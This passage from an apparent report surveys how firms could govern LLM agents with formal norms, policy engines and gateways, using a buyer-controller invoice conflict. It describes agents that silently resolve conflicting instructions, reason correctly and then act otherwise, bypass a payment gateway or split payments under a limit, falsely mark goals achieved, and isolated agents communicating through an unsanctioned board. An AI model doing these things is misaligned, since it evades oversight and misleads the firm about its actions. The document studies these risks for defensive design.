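In the Cournot market, a fine reduces the profit that each agent has to maximize. A purchasing agent instructed to pay approved invoices on time has no such goal. If the firm deducts 100 points from its score, the agent may treat the deduction as bad news, a sign that it misunderstood the task, or irrelevant text. The deterrence condition can't predict which, because it applies only when the loss matters to the agent.

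Agents with a clear payoff can be very sensitive to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a choice between a local option and a query, with payoffs that varied across 67 cases. The model switched between them exactly where the payoffs implied it would.

Sanctions may still fail when other agents have to impose them. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and some versions let them pay to punish others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that such punishment supports cooperation among humans but brought no gain among language-model agents of any size tested. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes the underlying temptation to let others pay for enforcement while enjoying the benefits. The Controller avoids this problem because it imposes sanctions automatically.

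Removing abilities seems better than giving agents an explicit aim, such as keeping as many points as possible, because agents with that aim might neglect useful work that carries any risk of a penalty. In Pierucci and colleagues' framework, each status can determine which actions remain available. A purchasing agent could lose the right to make payments above €500 after one breach and all payment rights after three. This limits the damage even if its status doesn't affect the agent's choices, provided it has no other way to pay. Because this works mainly by restricting the agent, its success would not show that the agent had been deterred.

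### Testing a clash between two roles

The Cournot experiment doesn't test what happens when norms conflict. The instruction to maximize profit gives the firms a reason to break the rules on collusion, but a firm can always follow those rules by accepting lower profits. The agent that must pay the €1,400 invoice as buyer but is forbidden to pay it as controller can't follow both norms.

Suppose a firm put that agent under the same ladder and sent it a €1,400 invoice every week. In the first week it would receive a warning, either for exceeding the limit or for paying late. Further breaches would lead to a fine and then a suspension. The agent could not return to good standing, because every new invoice would cause another breach. The Controller checks whether the manifest permits each sanction, but not whether the agent had any way to comply. To prevent this, the designer would have to declare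 another move in the manifest, such as from active to "awaiting a manager's decision" when two rules conflict over one invoice.

An experiment could give the same agent €600 and €1,400 invoices and vary the penalties separately from the wording of the rules. One group would face a penalty of 500 points for late payment and 100 for exceeding the limit, and a second would face the reverse. A third group would face equal penalties, and a fourth would see the rules without any penalties. If the penalties drive the agent's choices, it should pay the large invoice when the penalty for lateness is higher and withhold payment when the penalty for exceeding the limit is higher. If it makes the same choice in every group, something else must explain that choice, perhaps the wording or the model's training. The €600 invoices would show whether the penalties had made the agent too cautious to pay anything.

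The experiment should also vary how likely a penalty is. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) uses a procurement task with fines that range from $2,400, described as "unlikely but possible", to $7,200, described as "likely". Because the larger fines are also more likely, those levels alone can't show whether agents respond to p or to S. The difference matters to a firm because raising a fine costs almost nothing, while catching more breaches requires better monitoring.

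Finally, half the agents in each group should be able to refer an invoice to a manager, to test whether they recognize the conflict and ask for a decision before the five days run out. The other agents have to break one of the norms, and the experiment shows which one they break.

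## How well language models apply and reconcile norms

The older frameworks give agents their norms in a formal notation, so an N-2APL agent can't misunderstand the controller's limit. A language-model agent reads the limit as prose, in a prompt or a staff handbook. It may fail to see that the limit applies, lose track of it during a long task, or notice that it clashes with another rule and follow one without reporting the conflict. In published tests, models rarely misjudge a simple breach, but they often fail to complete work under a written policy and seldom report a conflict.

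### Recognising a breach

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models that accept text and images: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They chose five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering in a park, and had GPT-4o write six short stories about each. In five of them, a character either obeys the norm, with or without praise, or breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds both the offender and the other bystanders who did not object. GPT-4o then turned every story into a four-panel comic strip.

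For each story, the models had to name the norm and the person it applied to, and answer six yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone scolded the offender. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key. Outside readers checked it for two of the norms and agreed with more than 95% of it.

On average, the models answered 95.3% of the questions correctly for text and 83.6% for comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.8% and 92.5%, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92.0% and 76.7%. The hardest story was the one with the scolded bystanders, which involves a metanorm, a norm about how people should respond when somebody breaks a norm. Its median score, for text and images together, was 75%, compared with 95.8% for the other stories about breaches. Enforcement in an organization depends on metanorms, such as an inspector's duty to check hospitals, so a firm that used a model to supervise its enforcers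 would be relying on the models' weakest skill in this test.

Although the models are old, their high scores probably overstate their ability. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. The models' training also covers common norms such as not littering, whereas a firm's €1,000 payment limit appears only in its own documents. Each story has a single norm, and the model only has to answer questions about it.

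### Following a policy through a whole task

An agent at work has to apply a policy while it talks to people and changes records. Many tests of this follow the design of τ-bench. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it, a simulated customer wants something, such as an earlier flight, and the agent has database tools and rules on matters like refunds and change fees.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, ThinkingBox-Bench, with 507 tasks. The agents serve customers in retail, travel and car insurance, or handle staff requests at a bank and a consulting firm. The policies run from 945 to 3,684 words. The simulated user holds back some facts until the agent asks for them. When the conversation ends, a program inspects the databases and fails the attempt if a required change is missing or the agent has changed anything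 it shouldn't have. Each model tried every task 20 times.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade will help.

The right-hand column matters more to a firm that processes the same kind of request every day. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks every time. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on fewer than one task in a thousand. Its failures are therefore concentrated in the remaining tasks, and a firm could find many of those by repeated testing. Qwen3.8-27B is harder to use safely because it completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a firm could learn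 very little from a successful demonstration.

Results also varied by department. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail attempts but only 50% of travel bookings. It is unclear whether long policies confuse the model. The travel policy is the longest of the five and the retail policy the shortest, but booking tasks also take twice as many actions on average, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68% of them.

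Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures, averaged across models, to tool use. The agents did not recover after an error, an unmet precondition or a search that found nothing, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. The classification has no category for misreading a policy, so the test measures how often agents fail at office work under a policy, but not how often they fail because they misread it.

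Sometimes the policy itself is flawed. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 places where the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, are silent, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents tried this and others refused, and the benchmark counted only one of these answers as correct.

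GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 37% of attempts at the seven airline tasks affected by such gaps and 51% of attempts at the others. GPT-5 had the largest difference, 32% against 65%. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the benchmark's maintainers independently revised all seven. They revised the tasks one at a time without changing the policy, and two tasks that depend on the same clause ended up with opposite correct answers.

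A payment limit can easily have a gap like this. The controller's limit in the invoice example covers instalments. If the handbook instead said only that controllers "may not make a payment above €1,000", one agent might pay the €1,400 invoice in two instalments of €700 while another refused to, and both could defend their reading.

The retail policy also had gaps, but they caused no failures because the tools closed them. For instance, once an agent has modified an order, the order's status changes and the software rejects further modifications. This is regimentation, and it makes all agents behave alike. But whoever programmed the tool has then decided what the policy means, perhaps without noticing. Cao points out that the retail policy is both simpler and better enforced, so comparing the two policies can't show which difference matters more.

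### Which instruction wins

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied a conflict close to the invoice problem. They gave models a prompt with two opposed roles of equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs of roles included buyer and seller, and risk-taker and risk-avoider. The five models were fairly small: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

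When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether one agent could satisfy both roles, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers. When the models were given ordinary tasks, they declared the conflict in only 22%, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no hint of a conflict in 42%.

In 45% of the task answers, the model sided with one role. It blended the roles in 30% and answered from each role in turn in 23%. It declined to answer or asked the user which role to follow in only 2%, though most firms would want an agent to do this with the €1,400 invoice. Of the blended answers, 35% still leaned towards one role. Some roles also dominated more often than others. With the buyer and seller pair, the buyer dominated 48% of answers and the seller 14%.

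The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 labelled the answers. A second model's labels gave similar figures for how the answers resolved the conflict but differed more on whether they acknowledged it, so the 22% figure is less certain.

*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found that models favour certain roles. It uses more than 13,000 scenarios in which two of a person's roles make incompatible demands of varying urgency. The models' choices depended mostly on which role they preferred, and much less on urgency. An agent with such a preference might treat an invoice from an electricity company that is about to cut off the supply as no more urgent than one for stationery.

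The way a prompt presented the two roles changed how the models dealt with a conflict between them. Lee and colleagues compared prompts that joined the roles in one phrase, prompts that described them separately ("As a buyer… As a seller…"), and prompts that merged the descriptions without naming either role. Separate descriptions led to more answers that dealt with each role in turn, while merged descriptions led to more one-sided answers. On average, about 28% of answers would have to change category to turn one format's mix of answers into another's, compared with 3% for simple paraphrases of a single format. A firm that condensed its buyer and controller handbooks into one job description might therefore make the clash harder to see in the agent's answers.

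The order of the roles hardly mattered in that experiment, but order mattered a great deal in *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models of the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Most of the conflicting instructions were single lines, such as two that set different naming styles for the same data field. When both lines were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first, depending on the model and its settings. When each line had its own message, only 23% to 63% did.

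The results may differ because a model is unlikely to favour one naming style over another, but may favour buyers over sellers whatever the order. Both order and preference could affect the invoice clash, since the firm will have to put one of the two norms first and the model may lean for or against paying suppliers.

Developers usually put the firm's own rules in the system message, which opens the conversation and is meant to outrank what comes later. Laddha and colleagues found that how often it does depends on the model. When a later line contradicted a rule in the system message, gpt-oss-20b followed the rule 63% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 76%. OpenAI had trained both models to respect this ranking. Qwen 3.5 models followed the rule 12% to 42% of the time, and Qwen 3 models 6% to 17%.

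Stating the priority explicitly helped some models. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the models to follow the one with the lower number. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5-122B did so in 95% of the replies that obeyed either instruction, up from 76% with the mode off. But if replies that obeyed neither instruction also count as failures, no model reliably kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time. Even if a firm's prompt said that the finance director's norms outrank the purchasing manager's, as *lex superior* requires, the agent would still sometimes fail to follow the finance director's when the two conflict.

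These models almost never reported a conflict. A keyword search found a warning or a hedge in at most 2.9% of replies that chose between two instructions, though such a search can miss unusual phrasing. In two other tests, some models reported conflicts somewhat more often. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that Qwen never explicitly acknowledged a clash between system and user instructions, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 20.3% of cases, the highest rate. When GPT-4o models did acknowledge a clash, they almost never followed the lower-ranking instruction. In *ConInstruct* (2025), the models could detect conflicts but didn't mention them in most responses, though Claude models mentioned them more often as the number of conflicts grew. Stronger models may well behave better than the small and open-weight ones that dominate these experiments, so a firm would have to test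 the models it uses.

An agent can choose the right instruction and still fail to carry it out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes models that overlook an instruction, models that rank the instructions wrongly, and models that reason correctly and then act differently. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies this distinction to tests in which the system message sets one task and the user sets another. Before extra training, six models produced exactly the answer that the system message required in only 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. Among responses that matched neither task, the most common problem for eight of nine models was reasoning correctly and then acting differently. The exception, Gemma 4 12B, more often overlooked an instruction, and it ranked the tasks wrongly in only 6.2% of these cases.

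An agent could therefore write in its reasoning that the invoice exceeds the limit and needs a manager's approval, and then pay it anyway. A firm that audited only the reasoning would miss the violation.

### Turning policy prose into formal norms

A firm that can't rely on its agents to report conflicts could check for conflicts itself, using the checkers and algorithms described in earlier sections. These tools need formal norms, which are slow to write. According to *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), an experienced coder encodes only four or five pages of law a day. Several research groups have therefore tried using language models to formalize norms.

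*PolicyKG* (2026) presents a system that turns institutional policies into machine-checkable rules. One step classifies sentences as obligations, prohibitions or permissions. Mistral 7B, a small model chosen partly because its output always followed the required format, classified 86.9% of 443 rules correctly. It was less accurate on text from another field.

That leaves about 58 rules with the wrong type, and such an error can hide a conflict. If the model read "buyers must pay approved invoices" as a permission, a checker that tests for joint compliance would find no conflict over the €1,400. The translation also has to get each norm's addressee, action, conditions and deadline right.

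An incorrect translation of a norm into code can look correct to the person checking it. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 translated four legal statements into code, and a person corrected it until the result seemed right. Three of the four accepted translations were wrong. One had to calculate the distance to a satellite, but it used a function that measured along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so a point 400 kilometres overhead counted as zero metres away. The model also left out time unless someone asked for it. If it did the same with the buyer's duty, the code would omit the five-day deadline, and the software would never record a late payment.

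Results from four statements and one old model don't show how often today's models make such mistakes, and according to the paper, newer ones should translate better. But these mistakes produce no error message, so a firm would need to test each translated norm on cases with known answers, such as a €600 invoice paid on day three and a €1,400 invoice still unpaid on day six.

Models can also search for conflicts directly in the prose. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) does this for documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Asking a model to list conflicts produced 16 reports, none of which was a real conflict. The paper's method, VeriSpec, groups related rules and has the model look for a situation in which two rules apply but cannot both be satisfied. The model then checks whether an exception or a priority rule elsewhere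 in the document resolves the conflict. VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, of which five were real. A simpler method using the same groups of rules reported 221, of which three were real.

In one reported conflict, a user supplies broken code, and one rule favours preserving the input while another favours returning code that runs. A person can read all thirteen reports, so eight false alarms seem acceptable. Conflicts that every method missed are a larger worry, because these counts don't include them.

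VeriSpec's verifier is itself a language model. For the invoice, a firm could do better by having the model propose the pair of norms that seem to conflict and a satisfiability checker test whether any course of action meets both. The checker's answer would be certain only for the norms as encoded, so it could still raise a false alarm if the encoding omitted an exception stated in the handbook.

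### Whether a firm still needs formal norms

Chowdhury and colleagues think language models could free designers from encoding norms at all. They argue that formal norms have to be written by hand and that logical methods struggle with large, changing real-world settings, whereas a model can reason about a norm from an ordinary description of the situation. Bădică and colleagues note that the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s failed whenever a question fell outside their rules, and that their builders never found an efficient way to collect enough knowledge.

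*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this view. It compares language models with older tools for finding contradictions in privacy policies. PolicyLint, one of the older tools, reported five contradictions in ten policies, all in the retailer Shein's policy, and all five were false positives. The language models did better under every prompt tested, although there was no complete list of real contradictions to score them against. A model can also supply facts that a designer forgot to encode, for instance that settling an account usually means paying it.

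The opposing view is that a fixed record of norms is more valuable when the model reading it is unpredictable. Bădică and colleagues point out that nobody can tell a language model something once and have it remember reliably. A rule in the prompt lasts only for that session, and retraining is expensive. By contrast, people can read an explicit set of rules, change one, and trace how the system reached a decision. In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) reach a similar conclusion, although prose is central to their approach. They would build agents around detailed persona descriptions, because models can act on these, but would keep norms, commitments and memories in separate stores and give the model the relevant ones at each decision. Their argument is conceptual and isn't supported by an experiment.

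*PolicyGuard* (2026) tests software that turns an organization's policies into a review engine, which combines language models with formal rules to check contracts against those policies. The engine was right in 93.4% of decisions on average, and 92.1% of decisions were right in all ten repeated runs. It was more consistent than ordinary prompting. 97.0% of its decisions were the same in all ten runs, including almost 5% that were wrong every time. A firm can correct such a mistake once it finds it, but until then the mistake affects every contract of that kind. Random errors are harder to catch, because an agent that makes them may pass every test and fail the next day.

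The case for doing without formal norms is based largely on tasks where a model reads something and gives an opinion. It is much weaker for an agent that can spend money, because such an agent needs to comply every time and report when it can't, and the models in these tests did neither reliably. Understanding a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In the market experiment, the written prohibition on collusion made almost no difference on average.

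A firm could encode only the norms on payments, deadlines and who may hold which role, have software outside the model check them, and leave the rest of its handbook as prose for the agent to interpret. The payment norms would then be in both the handbook and the software, and a change to one might not be made in the other. If the firm lowers the limit in its handbook from €1,000 to €800 but doesn't update the software, an agent that overlooks the change can pay a €900 invoice without the software flagging it.

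## Putting an organization model to work in a firm

Firms can already get software that decides whether an agent may take a particular action. This software handles permissions and prohibitions well but offers much less support for duties, so it is little help to an agent that is obliged to pay the €1,400 invoice but not permitted to do so.

### What current tools cover

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) compares current tools with what firms need to govern agents. It cites surveys in which a large majority of executives plan to deploy agents within three years.

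The tools differ in where the rules take effect. A2AS, a security framework for agents, mostly puts a firm's policies in the model's context and relies on the model to apply them. Its designers acknowledge that a model may misinterpret a policy or comply only in part. Other tools, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Cisco's gateway for tool calls, check each action outside the model before it runs. AMELI checks messages in much the same way. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries recommend checking every call, not just when the agent starts.

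A policy engine makes these decisions from rules written in a language such as Rego, Cedar or XACML. The table compares what Joshi and colleagues find in these languages with the parts of an organization specification.

| Part of the specification | What the policy languages offer |
|---|---|
| Role | an attribute of the agent that a rule can test |
| Permission, prohibition | full support |
| Obligation | nothing built into Rego or Cedar; XACML can attach an instruction to a decision but does not track whether anyone carries it out |
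| Exemption from an obligation | nothing built in |
| Priority between two rules | Cedar always puts the prohibition first; in Rego's engine it depends on the order in which policies load; XACML uses one method for a whole set of policies |
| Facts about the domain | the author lists each type of resource by hand |

Joshi and colleagues say that rule engines of this kind cannot express the missing parts. That seems too strong for obligations, because they also describe a workaround, which is to write a separate rule that checks whether an earlier event took place. But the firm would have to build deadline tracking itself. Without that, the engine would refuse the €1,400 payment every time the agent tried it, and nobody would learn that the supplier was still waiting.

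Their prototype, AgenticRei, adds the missing parts. It intercepts each tool call or message between agents and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. It then looks up the rules and permits or refuses the action. A permission can carry a duty. For example, an agent that installs software must notify the head of security. The prototype records the duty with a deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it.

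In one payments example, an agent may not make a high-value payment by itself. Treasury approval creates a permission, and a separate rule gives this permission priority over the prohibition. After making an approved payment, the agent is obliged to file a report with the financial authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt.

The printed policy does not quite do what the text describes. Its only permission requires treasury approval, and it refuses anything that no rule permits, so by itself it would also block an unapproved €600 payment. It attaches the reporting duty to every approved payment, although the text limits this duty to payments above a threshold. A firm could fix both mistakes in a few lines once someone noticed them.

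Joshi and colleagues measured only the prototype's speed and did not test whether agents fulfil their duties. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough to check every payment. The prototype simulates the verification of approvals.

### A reinsurance office staffed by agents

*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that is closer to a whole department. The agents price treaties, which are contracts for reinsurance, or insurance for insurers. Dong, who works at Reinsurance Analytics, designed the group using a formal model called the Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP).

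Each workflow activates its own set of roles. Pricing a treaty needs seven: treaty interpretation, exposure (what the insurer has covered), hazard modelling, pricing, capital, portfolio and governance. The norms come from solvency law, accounting standards and the firm's own risk limits. Agents exchange four types of message, called State, Proposal, Critique and Constraint.

In one case, a treaty pays up to $100 million for coastal property losses above $50 million. It excludes "storm surge" but not "flood". The interpretation agent interprets the exclusion and sends its reading to the others. The hazard agent runs storm simulations, and the pricing agent proposes a price. The capital agent replies with a Constraint, because the firm's capital would fall below the required level in a bad year. The portfolio agent adds a Critique, because the firm already covers too much coastal property.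 The pricing agent revises its proposal, the capital and portfolio agents accept it, and the governance agent checks and records the result.

In the formal model, the norms define a set F of permitted combinations of a situation *s* and a joint action *a*, and the agents must stay inside it at every step *t*:

Pr[(s_t, a_t) ∈ F for all t] = 1

This is regimentation, since a breach has probability zero. In the experiment, however, the capital, portfolio and governance agents enforce the limits, and their instructions are prompts. A calculation engine may show that a price would leave the firm short of capital, but the capital agent still has to send the Constraint to enforce the limit.

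Dong tested the design on 500 invented treaties, with three random seeds and one unnamed model. The scores are normalized.

| System | Variation in price | Return on capital | Errors in reading clauses | Treaties referred to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| One language-model agent | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Separate roles, no governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
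| Separate roles with governance | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

In the third row, agents with separate roles but no governance made more errors reading clauses than a single agent did. Clause reading improved only when another agent checked the work. This suggests that the division into roles did not itself contribute to the improvement, though Dong gives it part of the credit. Prices did become steadier with separate roles alone.

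The last column is harder to interpret. The version without governance also lacks the human oversight agent, which decides when a person should step in, and Dong does not explain what made the referrals instead. Fewer referrals are an improvement only if the agents handle the remaining treaties correctly.

Dong does not report how often the agents broke a norm, which is the most important number for a firm. Dong reports only that the version without governance occasionally broke capital or portfolio limits.

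The model also does not resolve the invoice clash. Dong shows that any set of behaviours can be made compliant by replacing each forbidden action with the closest permitted one. For a controller with a €1,400 invoice, the closest permitted action is probably to pay €1,000, which leaves the supplier €400 short and the duty to pay unfulfilled. If that duty is a hard constraint too, no permitted action is left when the deadline arrives. Dong's proof that the agents always reach an acceptable outcome no longer applies, because it assumes they can replace every forbidden action with a permitted one. Dong leaves the resolution of norm conflicts to future work and accepts that real institutions have temporary waivers and softer limits, which may need ranked norms.

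### Few links to the older platforms

R-CMASP uses ideas from research on agent organizations but not its software. Few systems seem to run language-model agents on JaCaMo or on an electronic institution platform such as AMELI. An extension of JaCaMo by Baldoni and co-authors makes agents explain failures to each other so that the organization can recover, but it does not use language models.

Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, names electronic institutions as a theoretical foundation but builds new software. Agents subscribe to subjects in a shared knowledge base. Before notifying an agent about a new entry, the software checks whether the agent's declared purpose, location and other attributes allow it to receive the entry. In a test with 1,000 synthetic entries and 93 subscriptions, 78 of 158 notifications broke a policy when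 the check was off. With the check on, the software sent only the other 80.

This confirms that the code follows its rule, but the rule does not fully protect entries closed to marketing. It blocks agents that declare "marketing" as their purpose, but not agents that declare "mixed". Johnson's test could not reveal this because it measures compliance against the same rule. Johnson also points out that the check works only if agents describe themselves truthfully. A firm can avoid that weakness by assigning each agent's role itself.

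### The invoice in the firm's own systems

A firm can use the ideas of the older platforms without running one, because most elements of an organization model have a counterpart in systems that many firms already run.

| Element | In the firm | Taken mainly from |
|---|---|---|
| Role | an account with access rights, and a job description in the agent's prompt | MOISE, OperA |
| Role compatibility | a check when an account receives a second set of rights | MOISE |
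| Scene | a step in the invoice workflow, such as approval or payment | electronic institutions |
| Obligation | a task with an owner and a deadline | MOISE and its language NPL |
| Prohibition | a rule in the gateway to the payment system | electronic institutions |
| Sanction | loss of payment rights, or referral of the agent's work to a person | governance graph |

The role's prompt has to describe the job because, as Gürcan and Challenger argue, a bare label such as "assistant" does not specify how a language model should interpret situations or settle trade-offs. The gateway should also enforce the payment limit, because the agent may misread or overlook a limit in its prompt.

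Suppose again that one agent is both buyer and controller. The firm can first notice the problem when it assigns the second role to the agent's account. If it has declared the roles incompatible, the identity system rejects the assignment. If the firm needs the combination, the system allows both roles, and the €1,400 invoice eventually arrives.

If the firm tracked the task and used a gateway but did not link the two, the result would be much the same as in MOISE. The gateway would refuse the payment and the task would become overdue. AgenticRei would behave similarly if the firm attached the duty to pay to the permission to accept an invoice. Somebody would then hear about the problem, but only after the deadline.

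The firm could find the clash five days earlier with a trial request. Before the workflow assigns the task, it asks the policy engine whether the proposed owner would be allowed to pay this invoice in full. No money moves. In outline:

```
when a manager approves invoice Inv:
   for each buyer B:
      if the engine would let B pay Inv in full:
         give B the task "pay Inv", due in 5 days
         stop
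   give the manager the task "decide on Inv", due in 1 day
```

The workflow checks with the engine before it assigns a task, so the agent never receives a duty it cannot fulfil. The engine returns yes for the €600 invoice, and the agent gets the task. For the €1,400 invoice it returns no, so the workflow tries the other buyers and then the manager.

This takes little new technology, because the engine only has to permit or refuse an action, and Rego and Cedar engines already do this. It also covers every prohibition in the engine, whereas a hand-written detector in NPL finds only the clash its author anticipated.

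However, the trial request must be for the right action. If the task is to "settle the account", someone must have set up the workflow to treat settling as paying. The gateway must also add up all payments on the same invoice so that the agent can't get around the limit by paying in instalments.

Invoices of €600 and €500 both pass the daily budget of €1,000 if the engine checks each one on its own. The workflow should therefore set aside €600 when it assigns the first task. The second request would then bring the total to €1,100, and the engine would reject it.

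The firm can base sanctions on the same check. If the agent misses a deadline on a task that passed the trial request, and the rules have not changed since, the firm has reason to investigate and perhaps to remove the agent's payment rights. If an invoice is still waiting for the manager's decision, a delay should not count against the agent. The supplier's deadline still applies, though, so the manager needs a deputy to take over the task when the manager is away.

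### Policies that are too vague to encode

All of this assumes rules that a program can apply. Many policies say something more like "large payments need appropriate approval".

Language models can help turn prose into rules. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write rules in a logic that tracks what is true as events arrive. The seven applications included an online purchase, a committee vote and a formal debate, with rules about who may or must do what and which sanctions follow. For the six applications that came with data, the researchers ran the generated and hand-written rules on the same events and compared the results.

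In all six, at least one model's rules matched the hand-written ones perfectly or almost perfectly, but it was not always the same model. Claude's rules were perfect for the purchase and the vote, while GPT-5's were perfect for the debate. A firm without hand-written rules could not tell which model had got it right, but it could run several models' rules on the same invoices and look into every case where the results differ.

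The mistakes were small but serious. In the debate, a concession takes effect if it is unobjectionable *or* if nobody objects. Claude sometimes wrote a rule that required both. In a firm, the same mistake would turn a rule that allows payment if "a manager has approved the invoice or it is below €100" into one that blocks most payments. In the committee vote, Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes before a new round, so old votes could count again.

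Kouvaras and colleagues also gave the models descriptions that were far clearer than most policies. They numbered the conditions, stated when each situation begins or what must hold while it lasts, and warned the model about terms that would be defined later. The experiment therefore shows that models can encode precise prose, but not how they would handle a vague phrase such as "appropriate approval".

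The best solution is to have people rewrite in this numbered style the few policies that the gateway enforces, before a model encodes them. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide what "large" means. In R-CMASP, one role interprets the contract and every other role works from that interpretation. A firm could likewise put one person in charge of each disputed term. Its agents would then apply the same reading, although a mistake in that reading would affect every decision based on it.

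### Keeping the specification current

Even precise rules go out of date. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms. A firm introduces an agent that only advises, and staff then gradually relax the confirmation requirements and raise the thresholds. Eventually the agent acts by itself on serious matters, although nobody decided to give it that much power and the firm still governs it as a cautious trial.

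They would make the threshold part of the policy, so that raising it requires a recorded change. Each decision in their log also includes a fingerprint of the policy in force at the time, so if a payment were disputed, the firm could check whether the threshold was €1,000 or €800 that day.

Rules written about general classes can reduce the amount of editing. A hospital can forbid agents to read protected health information and separately record that a genetic test result is a kind of health information. The prohibition then covers genetic tests without any change to the rule. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with lists, where a new type of record stays unprotected until somebody notices the gap. But the same gap remains with classes if nobody puts the new type in the right class. Classes save editing when many rules refer to the same one, because adding a type to it once updates all of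 those rules.

Joshi and colleagues concede that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that their system still lacks a check for conflicts before the rules take effect. This gives a small firm a strong reason to encode very little. The gateway and the staff handbook can both take the payment limit from a single stored value, so that they stay consistent. Whenever that value changes, the workflow should repeat the trial request for every open task. If the limit falls to €800, this would find a €900 invoice that a manager had approved under the old limit.

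### Actions that the gateway does not see

A gateway controls only the actions that pass through it and that it can recognize. If the agent has a web browser and a company card number, it could pay the €1,400 in a supplier's online shop, and the gateway might record only that the agent had submitted a form. Agents may also find channels nobody intended them to have. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

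The most reliable remedy is to give the bank credentials and card numbers only to the payment service, so that the agent has to go through the gateway to spend money. The firm can then compare its bank statements with its task list every day. A payment without a matching task would show that the agent, or somebody else, had found another route. This can't prevent the first such payment, but it doesn't depend on anything the agent reports.

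In MOISE, an agent can mark a goal as achieved without having done anything. Joshi and colleagues are working on a version in which the recipient signs a digital receipt to confirm that a duty was fulfilled. The security office, for example, would confirm that it received a notification. For invoices, the workflow could wait for the bank to confirm the transfer before closing a task.

Neither measure covers harm that involves no payment. An agent could promise a supplier early payment by email, and the firm might learn of this only when the supplier complained. The grievance procedure that Criado and colleagues added to their water market would help because it lets the people affected report what the software missed.

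### Two departments with equal authority

The trial request passes the €1,400 invoice to a manager, but the firm still has to decide which one. If purchasing issued the duty and finance set the limit, both departments can reasonably claim the decision.

Joshi and colleagues find a wider form of this confusion in financial firms. The product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy. When somebody challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorized it.

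In their system, a priority rule specifies which of two named rules prevails. This is easier to inspect than a priority that depends on loading order. But someone must have the right to write the priority rule, and the heads of purchasing and finance may have no right to overrule each other. Joshi and colleagues would also like a procedure that lets a lower authority extend a higher authority's rules but not override them, though they regard this as an open problem. Such a procedure would not settle the invoice, because the purchasing department could not exempt its agents from the limit but could still add a duty to pay within five days, which is the duty that caused the clash.

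The decision therefore has to come from whoever both departments report to. That person can name one decision-maker for each type of clash and a default for when the decision-maker does not respond. For most invoices, the default should probably be to wait, since a late payment is usually easier to correct than a fraudulent one. The firm could make an exception for suppliers that can shut it down, such as the electricity company.

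### Who answers for a breach

Suppose the agent pays the €1,400 anyway. The log shows which account made the payment, but not who should answer for it.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) draw on research into human organizations to describe how software agents could hold each other to account. The process has three phases, in which one party explains what it did, the other questions the explanation, and the questioner then reaches a judgment and chooses a remedy. In their view, an agent should be able to take either role.

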